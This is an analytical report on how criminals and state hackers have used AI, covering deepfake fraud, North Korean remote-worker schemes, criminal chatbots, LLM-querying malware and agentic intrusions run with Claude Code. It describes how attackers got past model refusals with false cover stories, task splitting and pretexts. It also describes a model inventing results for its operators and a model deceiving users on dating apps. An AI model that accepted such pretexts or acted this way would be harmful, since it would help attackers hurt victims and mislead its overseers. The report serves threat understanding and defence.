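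The first comparable political case came between these two frauds, on 16 March 2022, when a deepfake of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell Ukrainians to surrender. Hackers broke into a news broadcast on the channel Ukraine 24 the same day, according to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022). Zelensky quickly answered with a real video. A Wired article in the AI Incident Database called the fake possibly the first deepfake used as a weapon in an armed conflict, but nobody knew who had made it.

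It was also unclear who was behind a September 2024 video call with the US senator Ben Cardin, GZERO Media's *Ben Cardin’s deepfake debacle* reported. The caller posed as Ukraine's former foreign minister, and looked and sounded like him. Cardin's staff became suspicious only when the caller pressed the senator on whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia, according to KSTP's *Sophistication of AI-backed operation targeting senator points to future of deepfake schemes*. An intelligence service might want the answer, as might a propagandist hoping to publish it.

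In June 2025, the security company Huntress reported that BlueNoroff, a North Korean state hacking group, had shown deepfakes of company executives to an employee of a cryptocurrency foundation, according to The Hacker News' *Deepfake Zoom Scam* (2025). On these dates, criminals were about three years ahead of states if a state made the Zelensky video, and about six years ahead if none did.

The real gap may be smaller, because a company that loses money to fraud tells its bank, its insurer and often the police, while someone who gives information to a person posing as a diplomat may never find out they were deceived. The dates also don't suggest that states learned from criminals. If the 2019 caller did use commercial software, any intelligence service could have bought it too.

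### North Korea's false remote workers

North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false names and takes most of their pay. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* puts the revenue from these schemes at nearly $800 million in 2024. That is about two-thirds of what the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimates North Korea stole in cryptocurrency that year. The Treasury adds that some workers use sensitive company data to extort their employers, so a false job can also give North Korea access to a network without hacking.

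To get and keep such a job, the worker needs an identity and must pass the interview, appear to live in the right country, and do the work. AI helps with most of this. A model can write a convincing employment history, prepare answers to technical questions, and write the code and the messages to colleagues. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that North Korean workers using its Claude models seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally without them, but were still passing technical interviews and "delivering work that satisfies their employers" (quoted in The Hacker News, *U.S. Treasury Sanctions DPRK IT-Worker Scheme*, 2025).

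If that is typical, North Korea can now fill these jobs with people it would once have had to train for years. But Anthropic sees only the workers who use its models, and it can most easily notice those who rely on a model most. North Korea was also placing IT workers abroad before language models could write useful code, so AI cannot account for all of the $800 million.

Even with AI, the worker needs an accomplice in the United States, because an American employer usually posts a laptop to an American address. The accomplice plugs the laptop in and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad. Someone who does this for many workers runs what prosecutors call a laptop farm. Christina Chapman ran one from her home and filled in identity forms for the workers. She charged them $176,850, according to Fortune (2025), and in July 2025 a judge ordered her to pay that sum and to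 forfeit another $284,000 meant for the North Koreans.

Courts later sentenced more people. The U.S. Justice Department described the largest of these cases in April 2026, and CyberScoop's *American duo sentenced for hosting laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* covered two more in May.

| Defendants | Part in the scheme | US companies deceived | Money involved | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
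| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | Laptop farms, at least 80 stolen identities | More than 100 | More than $5 million in revenue | 108 months for Kejia Wang |
| Oleksandr Didenko | Sale of stolen identities | 40 | More than $1.4 million forfeited | 60 months |
| Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince (separate schemes) | Laptop farms | Almost 70 | $1.2 million in revenue | 18 months each |

Some helpers earn little. In another case, which brought in about $1.28 million in salaries, two of the three Americans involved earned at least $3,450 and $4,500, according to the U.S. Justice Department. Most of the salaries went to the workers overseas. The schemes also need accomplices to move the money. In August 2025 the Treasury accused a Russian man of helping to turn nearly $600,000 in cryptocurrency into cash for a North Korean company that employs such workers.

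These prosecutions are better evidence of how the scheme operates than of its size. The Wangs' case covered several years, yet its $5 million is less than 1% of the Treasury's estimate for 2024 alone. Counting stolen identities doesn't give the number of workers either, because one person can apply under several names. The court cases are mostly about laptops, identities and payments, so the evidence on how workers use AI comes mainly from the companies that supply the AI.

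### Fake video calls to cryptocurrency staff

North Korean hackers also pose as recruiters, investors or business contacts. In the call that Huntress investigated, the attacker used the messaging app Telegram to ask the employee for a meeting. The calendar link seemed to lead to a Google Meet call but opened a fake Zoom site, where the fake executives persuaded the employee to install malware.

*UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering* (Inman and Hernandez, 2026) describes a similar attack by a group that overlaps with BlueNoroff. The attackers had taken over a real executive's Telegram account and used it to invite the victim to a call, where the victim saw what appeared to be a deepfake of another company's chief executive. The call seemed to have a sound problem, and following the instructions to fix it installed the malware. Mandiant, which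 investigated the attack, could not recover evidence that the attackers had used AI for the video.

That doubt matters because the faces on such a call may be real. After an attack on a North American cryptocurrency company in January 2026, Arctic Wolf's *BlueNoroff Uses ClickFix, Fileless PowerShell, and AI-Generated Fake Zoom Meetings* examined more than 950 files from a server the group used. Much of the video was genuine webcam footage. When somebody joined a fake meeting, the page secretly recorded them, and the attackers later played the recording to the next victim. Arctic Wolf identified 100 further targets in this material.

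Arctic Wolf confirmed only eight files as AI-made, all still images from ChatGPT that carried a signed record of their origin. Eight is a minimum, since many AI tools don't leave such a record. Seven of the images were portraits named after real people, and each had a matching video. From this and other traces of editing, Arctic Wolf concluded that the attackers had put AI-generated faces on footage of someone nodding and gesturing. This conclusion is plausible but less certain than the finding about the still images.

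The fakes didn't have to be very good. The page played clips in a loop and moved the "active speaker" marker around at random. Eight seconds after the victim joined, it displayed a message saying their software needed an update. The attackers had full control of the computer less than five minutes after the victim's first click. The Arup fraudsters, by contrast, had to convince an employee to keep sending money for a week.

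BlueNoroff put more effort into choosing whom to deceive and whom to imitate. It booked the January meeting about five months ahead, and 45% of the targets Arctic Wolf identified were chief executives or founders. Each successful attack gave the group new footage and contacts, and sometimes a Telegram account that the next victim already trusted. The group can use deepfakes to fill out a meeting when it has no footage of the right person, but its stolen recordings may be more valuable than the AI.

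### Do they share suppliers?

The clearest shared supplier in these cases sold stolen identities. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, pleaded guilty in November 2025 to a scheme that stole Americans' identities and sold them to overseas IT workers, "including North Korean IT workers", according to the U.S. Justice Department. The wording implies that he had other customers, though the department's later announcement of his sentence, *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*, mentions only North Koreans. His guilty plea is strong evidence of the sales, but it doesn't show that his customers dealt with one another or that he sold them any AI tools.

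Money launderers also serve both criminal groups and states. In May 2025 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes office, found that Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, had laundered at least $4 billion since August 2021. The total included at least $37 million from North Korean thefts and several hundred million dollars from online scams. Huione also ran a marketplace where sellers offered services to scammers. Customers for such services include the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, guarded sites where workers, many held by force, defraud people online.

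The compounds are an obvious market for face-swapping software, because their workers may have to appear on video as someone else. A North Korean group could buy it from the same sellers, but sharing a launderer with the compounds is not evidence that it does. BlueNoroff's known tools suggest a different source. It made portraits with ChatGPT and edited video with Adobe Premiere, which anyone can buy.

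Advertisements are even weaker evidence. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, found a March 2026 post on a hacking forum advertising a system that supposedly phones people, talks with them and ranks them by how likely they are to fall for a scam. A spy service could use such a system to look for potential informants, but the advertisement identifies no buyer, state or otherwise, and the seller had reason to exaggerate.

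The Arup fraudsters and BlueNoroff each held a video call full of fake colleagues. Newspapers had described the Arup fraud more than a year before Huntress published its findings on BlueNoroff, so BlueNoroff could have copied the idea, though it could also have thought of it independently.

### The same model in different hands

Anthropic can sometimes see what fraudsters and governments each ask the same model to do. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. During two weeks in April 2026, Claude posed as more than 4,700 invented people and talked to at least 25,000 real users. It sent about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 94 per user. Users had to buy credits to keep chatting.

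The studio still needed people to make video calls and follow users on social media, so it mixed paid workers into the apps, about one for every three AI characters. Another company's model suggested replies for the workers to send. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and the fraud was not visible in any single conversation.

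A Chinese operation against Uyghurs in Syria used Claude for far fewer conversations and took more care over each. Its operator, who spoke no Arabic, was looking for informants with access to Uyghur units in the Syrian army. Claude sorted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and helped identify people who were short of money, separated from family or disillusioned. It then drafted messages to them in Syrian dialect, translated replies as they arrived and, in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert, checked whether the messages were convincing. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

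The difference makes sense because one dating-app user is worth little to the studio, so it automated the whole conversation and accepted losing people who grew suspicious. A recruiter has only a few possible informants and could lose one with a badly chosen word. But the contrast rests on a handful of cases that Anthropic picked because they were unusual, and some groups do not fit it. Members of an exiled Iranian opposition movement combined the close imitation of an intelligence operation with the automation of a scam when they had Claude study about 8,400 posts by a real activist and then chat with his contacts in his name.

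Some influence cases also involved commercial suppliers. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 false news sites. It switched political sides depending on who was paying. An Istanbul company sold a platform with about a thousand fake accounts, aimed at Malaysian voters, and sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator. Anthropic found no evidence that the Istanbul company got the contract, or that any government directed LKM's work. Still, firms like these could sell the same product to politicians, businesses and security services.

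AI may be changing the cost of state deception more than its purpose. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Axios that AI was making surveillance cheaper but not changing whom governments target.

### Does AI make deception work more often?

Deception that takes less effort to produce is not necessarily more effective. Most of the influence campaigns that Anthropic found drew little or no real engagement, despite their output. Anthropic could not see whether anyone in Syria agreed to become an informant. Google thinks fluent, personal messages make phishing more effective, but gives no success rates from real attacks.

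Controlled experiments give a better comparison. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues sent phishing emails to 112 participants. Between 19% and 28% clicked the link in ordinary phishing emails, compared with 30–44% for emails written by the language model GPT-4. The rate was 69–79% for emails people wrote by hand using a set of rules for making messages persuasive.

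A year later, AI had closed the gap with human experts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) divided 101 participants among four kinds of email. Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click. Emails written by human experts got 54%, as did emails that AI researched and wrote without help, and AI emails that a person had checked got 56%. The AI found accurate and useful information about 88% of the participants.

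AI therefore more than quadrupled the success of generic phishing but did no better than a skilled person. Much of the gain probably came from tailoring each email to its recipient, which experts could already do. With an average of only 25 people per group, the true rate for the AI emails could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower, so the experiment can't rule out a real difference between AI and the experts. Even after clicking a link, a victim may still refuse to enter a password or run a program.

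These results suggest that AI would improve each email only a little for a spy service that already has good writers and few targets. A criminal group that used to send everyone the same message has much more to gain, because it can now research each recipient. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so the AI results may be lower than current models would achieve. The results also cover only email, and email click rates are a poor guide to how often a cloned voice or a fake video meeting succeeds.

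## Language models enter criminal and state hacking, 2023 to November 2025

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft described how state hackers were using language models for parts of an intrusion other than writing convincing emails. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) concluded that the company's models added little to what hackers could already do with public tools, and Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) reported no particularly novel attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a Chinese state group that had used the company's Claude model to do most of the work of its intrusions.

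### What state hackers asked chatbots to do

OpenAI closed the accounts of five groups: two Chinese, one Russian, one Iranian and one North Korean. The Russian group, APT28, which belongs to the GRU, asked about satellite communications and radar imaging, possibly for the war in Ukraine, and sought help with basic scripts. The North Korean group looked for experts on North Korea and drafted text, probably for phishing emails to them. The Iranian group had a model write an email to lure prominent feminists to a website the group had built. One of the Chinese groups mostly used the model as a search engine, and the model refused its requests for code that seemed to have a malicious purpose.

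Microsoft started with servers and accounts that it already associated with known hacking groups, then passed the details to OpenAI. This method identifies users well but misses any group that signed up from an unfamiliar address or ran an open-weight model. Still, the groups' requests are a reasonable guide to what experienced hackers thought a chatbot was good for in 2023. They are also consistent with the results of OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4, which involved outside security experts.

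By 2025 state hackers were asking more of language models. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that November that APT41 had used Gemini for help with the software it uses to control infected machines. A China-linked group asked Gemini to help it find flaws in a system it had broken into. When Gemini refused, the group said it was taking part in a hacking competition and got useful answers. The Iranian group MuddyWater posed as a student. Hackers who use a hosted model reveal some of their work to the company that runs it. MuddyWater gave Gemini a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

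### Criminal chatbots

Criminals could buy chatbots advertised as able to write the malware and phishing emails that ordinary chatbots would not produce. For *Malla* (2024), Lin, Liao and colleagues searched nine underground markets and forums and found 14 such services. They collected 212 examples from 2023, counting both these services and free projects of the same kind.

Most of the sellers had not built their own models. Lin and colleagues examined code and network traffic and found that BadGPT and XXXGPT passed customers' questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Other services used older OpenAI models or open-weight models without safeguards. Many sellers mainly contributed a jailbreak, an instruction that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.

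Some buyers of criminal language-model services received nothing. Lin and colleagues paid for three services, including the best known, WormGPT, and never received access. WormGPT took in more than $28,000 in two months, and some of that may have come from other buyers who got nothing. But a few services worked. DarkGPT and EscapeGPT could produce working malicious code that antivirus scanners missed. The services cost between $5 and $199, while a traditional malware seller charged $399.

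Sellers kept reusing other companies' models. The original WormGPT used GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and shut down in August 2023 after press coverage, according to Apostol's *New WormGPT Variants ‘keanu-WormGPT’ and ‘xzin0vich-WormGPT’ Rely on Grok and Mixtral* (2025). The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reported that a successor, which went on sale in February 2025, appeared to be xAI's Grok with added instructions. Google found that Xanthorox, advertised as a private, self-hosted AI, ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*.

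State services therefore had little reason to buy these chatbots, since they could open accounts with the same AI companies or download the same open models. Finished malware is different because the buyer needs no AI to use it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a seller in Britain who offered ransomware packages for $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have written the encryption without Claude. A state service could buy such a package as easily as Sandworm bought criminal malware, though Anthropic reported no state customers.

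### Malware that calls a model

Malware normally contains the commands it will run, so an analyst who gets a copy can read them and write a rule to detect other copies. In June 2025 Google found two programs that instead requested code from a language model while running.

APT28 was using one of them, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. It was the first malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen query a language model in a live operation. PROMPTSTEAL was disguised as an image-generation program. While the victim used it, it prompted an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba for Windows commands to gather information about the computer and copy documents. It ran the commands without checking them, then sent the results to APT28's server. The model was on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Google thinks APT28 probably used stolen credentials to access it.

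The other program, PROMPTFLUX, was still experimental. Its author wanted Gemini to rewrite the program regularly so that antivirus software would not recognise it. The samples Google examined had unfinished features and could not yet break into a computer or network. Google did not identify the author, but the file names seemed designed to attract all kinds of users, which is more typical of criminals seeking money than of spies.

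| | PROMPTSTEAL | PROMPTFLUX |
|---|---|---|
| User | APT28, part of Russia's GRU | Unknown, probably seeking money |
| Model | Alibaba's Qwen, hosted by Hugging Face | Google's Gemini |
| What the model supplied | Commands to collect files and system information | New versions of the malware's own code |
| Status in 2025 | In use against Ukraine | In development or testing |

Here a state group moved before a probable criminal did. There is no sign that either learned from the other, since the two programs are written in different programming languages and use different models for different purposes. One example from each side is too few to show which side generally moves first.

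APT28 does not seem to have gained much from using a language model in PROMPTSTEAL. A few fixed commands could have collected the same files, so the main benefit was probably that analysts would not find those commands in the program. But the malware then depended on an outside company and on a model that might return a faulty command. About two years earlier, APT28 had been asking a chatbot for help with scripts, and PROMPTSTEAL automated much the same request.

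### An extortionist and a spy group use the same agent

Claude Code is an AI agent that Anthropic sells to programmers. It can write software and run commands on the user's computer, so it can also operate hacking tools. In 2025 Anthropic reported two campaigns that relied on it.

A criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected 17 or more organisations in a month. The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions, with preferred methods and a cover story that the work was authorised security testing. Claude then scanned for weaknesses in thousands of VPN endpoints, the systems that let staff connect to a network from outside. It helped the criminal collect passwords and reach other machines, and suggested ways to disguise tools that antivirus software had caught. Finally, it sorted the stolen files,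 used victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

The spy group, GTG-1002, had built a framework that ran several copies of Claude at once. An operator entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. The operators also told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for a flaw, and wrote and tested an exploit. It then stopped and submitted its findings for approval. In one example, these steps and the break-in that followed took Claude one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes.

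Once inside, Claude collected passwords and worked out which systems each one opened. It also searched databases and ranked the contents by intelligence value. In one example, Claude worked for two to six hours, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. Claude kept notes throughout, so a different operator could pick up the work. Anthropic also saw evidence that the group had handed lasting access to other teams, which would be ordinary practice for a large spy service.

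| | GTG-2002 (extortion) | GTG-1002 (espionage) |
|---|---|---|
| Found and disclosed | June and August 2025 | Mid-September and November 2025 |
| Targets | Government, healthcare, emergency services, religious institutions and others | About 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies |
| AI's share of the work | No percentage published | 80–90% of tactical work |
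| Human decisions | Methods, cover story and direction of the intrusions | Targets, use of exploits and passwords, and which data to keep |
| Results | Stolen data and demands from $75,000 to over $500,000 | A handful of confirmed intrusions |
| Errors | Some failed attempts to hide malware | Passwords that did not work, public information presented as secret |

The extortionist, GTG-2002, seems to have had a higher success rate than GTG-1002, but it could scan the internet and attack any organisation with a weak point, while GTG-1002 had to find a way into the particular organisations it wanted. Anthropic did not say whether any of the extortionist's victims paid, so we don't know how much money the campaign made.

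The 80–90% figure covers only the work done during the attacks, not building the framework. Anthropic's Jacob Klein called building it the hardest part and the one that took the most human work, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Klein's estimate that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI is a more useful measure of how much AI helped. The operators had to use some of the labor saved to check results, because Claude's reports of working passwords were sometimes false.

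GTG-1002 carried out its attacks mostly with public security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group's own software mainly connected Claude to these tools. Anthropic inferred that the method could spread quickly, which is reasonable because another group could download the same tools and would only have to build or find the connecting software. By the end of 2025, the Chinese group APT31 was trying out HexStrike, a public framework that makes this kind of connection, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group.

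### Did criminals get there first?

Anthropic found the extortion campaign about three months before it detected GTG-1002. That gap is weak evidence that criminals led, because extortion is easier to notice than spying. GTG-1002 must also have spent some time building its framework before September, and Anthropic has not published a start date.

The same August report describes an earlier user who was probably working for a state. Over nine months, this Chinese hacker used Claude in attacks on Vietnam and apparently broke into major telecommunications companies and government databases. The campaign must have begun by late 2024, well before Anthropic found the extortionist, so state hackers were not slow to start using the model. But this hacker used Claude more as an adviser and programmer than as an operator, so criminals may still have been the first to let an agent run much of an intrusion.

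In February 2026, three months after Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were only "beginning to show interest" in building agentic AI capabilities. Each company may have described its own users accurately, since AI companies see mainly their own customers. Neither company could see a security service that ran a model on its own computers.

The release of a suitable, publicly available product probably explains the timing better than one side teaching the other. Klein told CyberScoop that in March 2025 attackers were still copying and pasting from chatbots, and that they began producing code faster once Claude Code came out. The extortionist and the spies could each have seen for themselves what the tool could do. Anthropic published its account of the extortion campaign only a few weeks before it detected the spies, GTG-1002, so even if they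 read it, they had little time to build a framework and attack 30 organisations.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

Security researchers began to criticise Anthropic's account within days. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, that defenders can look for in their own networks. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* compared Anthropic unfavourably with the security company Volexity, which a month earlier had published indicators for another China-linked group that it believed was using language models.

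Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others. Those organisations could use them to look for the attackers, but nobody else could check the findings. Anthropic also did not name the victims or the tools. Former CISA director Jen Easterly welcomed the disclosure but pointed out that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done equally well, according to CyberScoop.

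Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the announcement a "marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic had an interest in the story, since it sells AI for defence and used the same publication to encourage security teams to adopt it. But it also admitted that hackers had got past its safeguards and that its model had invented results, and neither admission helps to sell the product. LeCun also had an interest, because Meta had released open models.

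Another objection was that the attack sounded too easy. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Expert opinion at the time gave him some support. In an October update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that AI systems were still significantly weak at carrying out a whole attack without human guidance, and that people working with AI were the main near-term threat. GTG-1002 fits that description quite well, because a person checked Claude's work at several points and the attack could not proceed without approval.

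Anthropic's descriptions of autonomy also changed. In August, Klein said Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" in the extortion case, according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. By November, Anthropic was contrasting GTG-1002 with the extortion case and saying that people had remained "very much in the loop" in the earlier operation. Both descriptions can be true if Claude carried out every stage while the criminal directed it. But each made whichever case was newest sound like a larger step.

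The attribution to China raised separate doubts. Klein cited overlaps with the servers and behaviour of earlier Chinese state hackers, and targets that would have interested the Ministry of State Security. The operators also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence because they are easy to fake. The server overlap could be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published it. China's Foreign Ministry responded that the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

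Critics also asked why Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner could watch them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought they might have wanted to be caught, as a message to Washington. A simpler explanation is that Claude Code worked better than their other tools and they expected their cover story to work. It worked long enough for them to get into several networks.

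### Which doubts remain

Tentler's objection no longer holds, given evidence from 2026. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group, drawing partly on breaches that Mandiant had investigated, described a shift to "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. Google, like Anthropic, sells AI, but CISA doesn't, and CISA has also responded to numerous incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks. Spies, thieves and activists have all now used agents to run intrusions. Attackers clearly can get models to do this work, so the basic claim about GTG-1002 no longer depends on trusting Anthropic.

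The evidence better supports Beaumont's view that the attackers were not inventing anything new. His view matches CISA's assessment of the frameworks, and in late 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no breakthrough capabilities among the state groups it tracked. But attacks can do more damage without being new. If Klein's estimate is right, GTG-1002's framework let very few people do the work of ten with tools that anyone could download.

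The invented passwords are a weaker objection now than in 2025, because attackers have since gained access to much more capable models. Later attacks show that a campaign like GTG-1002's is possible, but Anthropic's account is still the only public source for the claims that AI did 80–90% of the work and that the group worked for China, and for the number of organisations it entered.

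## AI agents run intrusions for spies, thieves and activists, December 2025 to November 2026

The operators of GTG-1002 gave Claude a target, let it work for hours and approved its most important steps. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that this way of working had spread across "every class of actors we investigated". It based this on hacking operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included Russian spies, several groups of thieves, a lone activist, and a group in China with no known employer.

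All of them used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its more capable Fable and Mythos models, so these cases may understate what attackers could do with the best AI of 2026.

### Spies and thieves with the same model

GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage group. Anthropic considers its attribution consistent with public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the SVR hackers also known as APT29. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies.

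The group was most interested in military drones. It copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone parts and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out how the system was built, which suppliers it depended on and what the company planned to sell next. To reach people who were harder to attack at work, the group broke into at least three companies that run hotel guest Wi-Fi. It used stolen guest records to identify Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers.

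AI agents did much of the routine work. They set up phishing websites, sent the emails, watched for victims and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Other agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did. The operators stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions, but they still chose the targets.

Anthropic argues that this reverses an old advantage of defenders, who could force a spy service to spend time and money on new malware by learning to detect the old. It rightly qualifies the claim with "at least in theory", since it does not report how long a rebuild took or how often the new version got past a real victim's defences. Outsiders can check more of this case than of the GTG-1002 case, because Microsoft had published its own account of the hotel method in July and Anthropic released indicators of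 compromise, which Kevin Beaumont had complained were missing in 2025.

The thieves in Anthropic's account were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them, a French speaker, used ten rented cloud servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. Most of this person's confirmed break-ins began with a credential from that search or a similar one. Unlike GTG-20006, which chose its targets first, this thief found a way in before learning who the victim was.

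Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which open an account without a password, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. At another software provider, an attacker used Claude to help take data from thousands of customer organisations. In a separate intrusion, the attackers started with one stolen developer token and had full control of a company's cloud systems about three hours later.

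These people often didn't understand the networks they were in. They told Claude what they wanted, such as customer data, and left it to find the data. Their own security was poor in places, and the French speaker exposed a server's address and several passwords. Even so, one technology provider lost more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, and the thieves put it on a public website to press the company to pay. Anthropic does not report whether it did.

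Anthropic linked the affiliates to one another, and to ShinyHunters, by their similar methods and aims. Such similarity is weaker evidence than it used to be, because people who give the same model the same sort of task will tend to produce similar intrusions, whether or not they have been in contact.

### Two undergraduates and no known client

A third group, GTG-10007, probably worked from Changsha, in China's Hunan province. Anthropic identified two of the group's members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

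The group targeted about 50 organisations. It took student data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in South-East Asia. It also ran what Anthropic calls an exploit foundry, in which AI agents took apart the software of network and security products, guessed where it might be weak, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in the group's own laboratory. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic does not report how many were real, but the group did confirm several new flaws in a major security product.

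The main reason to call GTG-10007 a state operation is what it looked for. It mapped government networks in the Middle East, Europe and South-East Asia. Thirteen AI agents ran on a schedule and collected public documents about the US military and other countries' defence policy. Another program summarised the documents in the style of intelligence reports and sent the summaries to a portal. Two students would have little need for a portal to share summaries with each other, so somebody else may have been reading them. Anthropic does not identify any readers.

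The choice of victims for manual hacking suggests the opposite. The automated searches covered much of the world, but the members manually hacked only victims in China. A foreign intelligence service has little reason to break into Chinese companies, and students who did so without permission would risk arrest.

A contractor might do all of this. A small team could build up exploits and intelligence reports before it had a buyer, as i-Soon allegedly did with stolen data, and practice on companies at home. The work could equally have been a private project by people who wanted jobs at security companies and had learned what such companies sell. Tim Maurer's categories of delegation, orchestration and sanctioning don't help, because even sanctioning requires a state that knows about the hacking, and nobody has shown that any Chinese agency knew about this group. A contract, a payment or a list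 of requested targets would settle whether the group was a contractor.

The theft of Mexican government data raises a similar problem, but there is far less evidence about the person involved. In February 2026 the Israeli company Gambit Security reported that an unidentified hacker had taken about 150 gigabytes from Mexican government bodies over about a month, beginning in December 2025. The hacker mainly used Claude and asked ChatGPT for some further advice. Some of the agencies said they had found no breach. The stolen files reportedly included taxpayer and voter records, which a fraudster could sell and a foreign service could use to find people, so the choice of data does not reveal the motive. Before AI agents, investigators might have taken a month-long campaign against several government bodies as a sign of a well-staffed group.

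### One activist, 42 targets

GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking political activist. In the spring of 2026, this person used Claude to attack European political parties, news outlets, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14.

The activist usually got in through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, that let them create an administrator account. Claude helped write and test the exploit, which worked on at least four websites. Agents extracted about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from a platform for managing political campaigns. The activist also took details of party members and donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from minors.

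Working alone with Claude's help, the activist built a search engine that combined the stolen records with tens of millions of entries from older breaches, including national health identifiers. The activist put it on the dark web, where anyone could look up people connected with the targeted political movement by name. This use of the data was the most unusual part of the case, because a spy service would have kept the database to itself and a thief would have charged for it.

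The activist broke into about a third of the targets, and GTG-1002 into only a handful of about 30. This difference doesn't show that the activist was more skilful, because small parties and think tanks that run WordPress are easier to enter than large technology companies and government agencies, and the activist also had better models.

### Did GTG-1002's method spread?

| | GTG-20006 | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | GTG-10007 | GTG-50029 |
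|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Russian intelligence, especially on Ukraine and drones | Ransoms and sale of data | Unclear; intelligence collection and exploits | Exposure of political opponents |
| Human skill | High, with a custom toolkit | Mixed; often did not understand victims' systems | Students with some industry training | Unknown without AI |
| Work done by people | Choice of targets, changes to agents' instructions | General goals, extortion | Development, use of results, hands-on intrusions in China | Choice of targets, publication |
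| Work done by AI | Phishing, malware repair, parts of intrusions, sorting of data | Nearly all of the work in one large theft | Search for flaws, reconnaissance, scheduled collection | Reconnaissance, exploit writing, extraction of data, software development |
| Speed | Several days to analyse one drone system | About 3 hours to control a cloud system; 34 hours for 2,100 token sets | More than a dozen possible zero-days in a month | At least 14 organisations in one spring |
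| Result | Mail from at least eight organisations, drone technology | Data from thousands of organisations | Student and citizen records, new exploits | 12–26 gigabytes of databases, a public search site |

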